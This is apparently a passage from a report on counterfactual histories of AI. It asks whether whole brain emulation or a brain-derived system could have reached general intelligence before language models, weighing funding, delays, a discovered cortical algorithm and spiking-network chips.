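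The evidence so far suggests that spillover is slower than Bostrom's argument implies. Jonas and Kording had complete data on a microprocessor and still couldn't work out its basic cycle. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) agrees with Bostrom that pursuing emulation would teach people how the brain works, but he expects wiring maps to reveal more about the brain's reward system than about its learning algorithms. The fly models haven't given AI developers a better learning method.

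Bostrom worried about brain-like AI arriving before whole brain emulation because he thought the AI would be less safe than an emulation. For this report, the order matters mostly for timing. AI built on a real principle of the cortex would count as brain-derived, so a brain-derived system could have arrived well before a full emulation. But language model developers could have used the same principle as soon as somebody published it, so the discovery might not have given the brain-based routes much of a lead.

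### Emulation needed deep learning

Emulation also depended on deep learning, a rival approach. Mapping a large brain requires software that can follow neurons through millions of images, and the methods that eventually worked were neural networks trained with backpropagation on GPUs. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom already thought that a shortage of good methods for processing and interpreting images was holding back brain mapping more than a shortage of images.

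Google's PATHFINDER tool, released in 2025, is a good example. According to Asimov Press, its developers trained a neural network on thousands of reconstructions that people had checked, so it learned how real neurons branch and curve. When the software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores how much the result looks like a real neuron, and the software rejects implausible joins that people previously had to catch. Even at the quoted speed of 67,200 cubic microns an hour, one cubic millimetre would take nearly 15,000 hours.

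Without such software, no plausible grant could pay for mapping a human brain. Proofreading a map of a mouse brain by hand would take more than a million people working for a year, and a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons.

The timing was also bad for emulation. In 2012 a Swiss group used deep networks on GPUs to win a contest in outlining neurons in electron-microscope images. Google researchers published the transformer five years later, and GPT-3 followed in 2020. Large brain maps take years to make even with good software, and emulation's supporters couldn't have scanned a human brain in the roughly eight years between the contest and GPT-3.

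E11 Bio's colour codes could reduce the need for clever tracing software. But they rely on expansion microscopy, which researchers first reported in 2015, and software still has to follow the colours through the images.

Machine learning can also fill in the numbers that scans don't supply, as it did for the fly's visual system. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out that, when doing this for a whole brain, training a component that works is much easier than training one that works as the human component does. The more of a model is trained, the more its abilities come from machine learning and the less it counts as a copy of a brain.

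### Rivals that didn't start from text

Researchers were also trying to build general AI without using text. Bostrom's 2014 list of routes included deriving intelligence from mathematical first principles and searching for it with huge amounts of computing, for example through genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary programs and keep the best. Neither route has come close to general intelligence.

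Deep reinforcement learning was a much more serious rival. It trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. DeepMind's 2015 system learned 49 Atari games with a single design, though it started from scratch for each one. In 2017 AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its method was also general, but each trained network could play only one game.

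Reinforcement learning systems needed a clear reward and an environment in which they could fail millions of times with little harm or expense. Games provide both, but most human activities provide neither, so it is unclear how soon reinforcement learning would have produced broad competence without language models. But it had more funding than the cortical theories, ran well on GPUs and was improving quickly. Researchers could also have trained ever larger networks to predict images and video.

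If DeepMind's agents had reached general intelligence before language models, people would have argued about whether neuroscience deserved the credit, because it inspired the agents' experience replay but not the deep networks that accounted for most of their performance. The agents resembled the brain only slightly more than language models do.

### Four altered histories

The table compares when language models would have arrived in each altered history with the earliest plausible date for a brain-derived system. The language model dates start from a baseline of 2020 (GPT-3) to 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). The emulation dates start from Schons's optimistic estimate of the late 2040s for a generic human emulation. All the dates are rough judgements.

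| What changes | Language models | Earliest plausible brain-derived system |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the money from 2005 | 2020–2026 | Late 2030s, by emulation |
| Language models arrive ten years late | 2030–2036 | Late 2040s, by emulation |
| Language models arrive twenty years late | 2040–2046 | Late 2040s, by emulation |
| Someone finds a cortical learning algorithm between 2005 and 2015 | 2020–2026, or sooner | 2015–2020 |
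| Cheap chips suit spiking networks | 2020–2026, or later | Late 2040s, by emulation |

The emulation dates for these histories don't account for a possible sudden discovery about the cortex, because nobody can estimate from money or hardware when one would happen.

### Ten times the money from 2005

In this history, one or more funders would have had to spend far more on brain-based AI and emulation than anyone did. Ten times the Human Brain Project's average budget would be about €600 million a year, or about €9 billion over the 15 years to 2020. That total is within the range the Wellcome Trust estimated for proofreading a single mouse brain by hand. A funder who started in 2005 would have had to pay for much of the work at those prices or wait for better software.

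The money would still have helped a lot, most of all in worm research, and a fly map might have arrived several years earlier. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that slow progress in one part of emulation holds back the other parts by reducing demand for their results. A large, steady programme could have fixed that by paying for scanning, tracing and modelling together.

It would probably have saved at most about ten years, because several of the necessary tools came from other fields or didn't exist until the 2010s. Moving Schons's optimistic date ten years earlier gives the late 2030s. His estimate already assumes spending of tens of billions of dollars, so ten years may be an overestimate.

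Money could also have paid for more guesses about the cortex. Numenta and Vicarious each tried a few ideas, and ten times as many teams would have tried more. But a bigger budget doesn't give a team a better guess, so the extra money would have added only some chance of the discovery in the third history.

### Language models arrive ten or twenty years late

A short delay in the development of language models is easy to imagine. Google's researchers might have published the transformer a few years later, or OpenAI might have kept most of its staff working on games. A ten-year delay is much harder to imagine, because next-word prediction was an old idea and the first GPT model was cheap to train. Hundreds of laboratories could have afforded the experiment, and all of them would have had to ignore it or miss its significance for ten years.

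Slower chips could also have delayed language models for a long time. But they would have slowed emulation too, because it relies on image networks to trace neurons and on computers to run brain models.

Suppose the delay happened anyway and affected nothing else. A ten-year delay would move the dates to beat to 2030 to 2036, long before Schons expects a human emulation. A twenty-year delay would move them to 2040 to 2046, so a human emulation in the late 2040s would still arrive just too late. Schons's error bars also extend further toward later dates, and with the long delays he allows for, emulation would miss by a much wider margin.

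The extra time would help brain-like AI more than emulation, because neuroscientists would have better recordings by the 2030s and brain-like AI doesn't require a complete brain. But it would help reinforcement learning and video prediction just as much, and those methods were already improving. Another deep network would therefore be the most likely to reach general intelligence first.

### Someone finds a cortical learning algorithm

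In the third history, somebody between 2005 and 2015 works out how the cortex learns and writes a program that learns the same way. This history is the hardest of the four to assess, and the only one in which a brain-derived system plausibly reaches general intelligence before 2020.

One reason to take brain-inspired AI seriously is that brains work, so physics allows whatever the cortex does to learn. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, divides the brain into a learning system, which acquires its knowledge during life, and a steering system, which supplies drives such as hunger and social instincts. In the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), he discussed why brain-inspired approaches might be the most plausible route to AGI, years after language models had taken the lead.

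If the learning system runs one fairly simple algorithm, a small team could have found it without mapping a brain. Backpropagation is a precedent, since its power became clear only after about 25 years, once the necessary chips and data existed. An equally simple rule could have appeared in a neuroscience journal in 2008 without anyone noticing its importance.

Computing power probably wouldn't have ruled it out either. The roadmap's estimate for a model of groups of neurons is $10^{15}$ FLOPS. Running that for a 20-year upbringing would take

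$$10^{15} \times 6.3 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds} \approx 6 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is about a thirtieth of the computing used to train GPT-4. Titan, the fastest supercomputer at the end of 2012, ran at about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPS, so in theory it could have done that much computing in a little over a year. An algorithm found in 2010 could therefore have produced a general system between 2015 and 2020, allowing several years for engineering and false starts. This assumes that an efficient program needs no more arithmetic than the roadmap's abstract model, and nobody knows whether that is true.

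The existence of the brain doesn't show that anyone could have found its algorithm in those years. The sun proves that nuclear fusion works, but we can learn very little from it about when engineers will build a fusion power station. Gershman argues that scientists need the right mathematical idea before they can recognise it in data, and this is a reason to expect a long wait.

The algorithm might also have disappointed its discoverers if, as Lillicrap and colleagues suggested, it only approximates backpropagation.

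Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who works on brain mapping, has a different reason to think the learning rule isn't enough. In a 2016 paper, *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, he, Greg Wayne and Kording proposed that the brain's power comes partly from having many cost functions, which define what each area learns to do better, and that these change as the brain develops. If so, someone who found the learning rule would also need to know which cost functions evolution gave the brain, and when each one applies.

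Maps could eventually help with this, but even today's maps of cubic-millimetre pieces of cortex did not exist in 2010. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, call these maps "scientifically dazzling but strategically insufficient" because they leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour.

Language models are evidence against the strongest version of this objection. Predicting text is a single, simple goal, yet networks trained to do it learned a very wide range of things. A cortical algorithm trained on the same text might not have needed the brain's own goals. But such a system, like a language model trained by predictive coding, would have been more another kind of language model than an alternative that reached general intelligence first.

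Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of the chance of discovering a common cortical algorithm in a given decade. Under the rule, after $n$ trials without a success, the chance of success on the next is $1/(n+2)$. Mountcastle published his idea of such an algorithm in 1978, and nobody had found it by 2026. Treating each decade as a trial gives $n = 5$ and a chance of one in seven per decade. That is probably too high for 2005 to 2015, when recording tools were worse than they are now, and it covers only the discovery, not building a general system from it. The chance of a brain-derived system reaching general intelligence first by this route was therefore probably well below one in seven, though there is no good argument that it was zero.

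### Chips that suit spiking networks

The fourth history changes what Hooker called the hardware lottery. A mass-market product would have to need chips that work only when a signal arrives, the way video games needed GPUs, and no such product of the 2000s obviously did.

Without a mass market, such chips developed slowly. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a neural-network chip from 1996 that could do 1.7 billion synaptic updates a second. Simulating a brain with $10^{15}$ synapses, each receiving one spike a second, would take nearly 600,000 of them. They also describe a reprogrammable chip that simulated one motor neuron about ten times faster than ordinary software, though its designers would have needed new techniques to simulate large, densely connected networks. Twenty years of investment on the scale that GPUs received would surely have improved such chips a great deal.

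Even with the best spiking hardware, a project in 2015 would still have had to invent a training method or adapt backpropagation. Better chips would have given emulation more speed decades before anyone had the data to use it, so the earliest date in this history is still the late 2040s.

Cheap spiking chips would have mattered much more combined with the third history. If the cortical algorithm relies on spikes and sparse activity, a researcher who found it in 2010 might have abandoned it because they couldn't test it at a useful size on GPUs. The right chips could have prevented that. But a brain-derived approach is less likely to have won if it needed both changes than if it needed only one.

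If the new market had replaced the GPU market instead of adding to it, both language models and the networks that trace neurons would have arrived later.

### Is the contest still open?

All four histories assume that language models reached general intelligence first, or at least count as general by some reasonable standard. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, disagrees. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026) reports that he calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

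LeCun set out an alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He argued that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while machines need far more practice, because people already have a model of how the world behaves, which they learn mostly by watching. He proposed training machines to predict an abstract version of what will happen, leaving out unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. The machines would plan by trying out actions in the resulting model.

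LeCun noted that many of the modules in his design have counterparts in the mammalian brain. But engineers would train it with backpropagation, so it is closer to language models than to any of the approaches that follow the brain more strictly. If he is right, the first system to reach general intelligence won't be a language model, but it may not be brain-derived either.

His position has become harder to defend since GPT-6 Astra did so well on unfamiliar games. A supporter could fairly answer that Astra isn't a pure test of text prediction, because developers now train language models heavily by reinforcement learning after training them on text. But that also means reinforcement learning, one of the main rival approaches in 2015, has become part of the method it was competing with.

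Even if the outcome is still open, emulation seems unlikely to come before AGI. People who follow both fields mostly expect AGI first, and Byrnes wrote in 2023 that people worried about AI risk had long seen emulation before AGI as desirable but unrealistic. Schons's dates support that judgement in 2026.

Some people have tried to change the order deliberately. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), which Sandberg co-hosted, explored whether researchers could speed up emulation or brain-computer interfaces enough to reduce the danger from AI. Salamon had already raised the option of deliberately putting emulation second, by using a partly developed AGI to produce emulations that would then help build more advanced AI.
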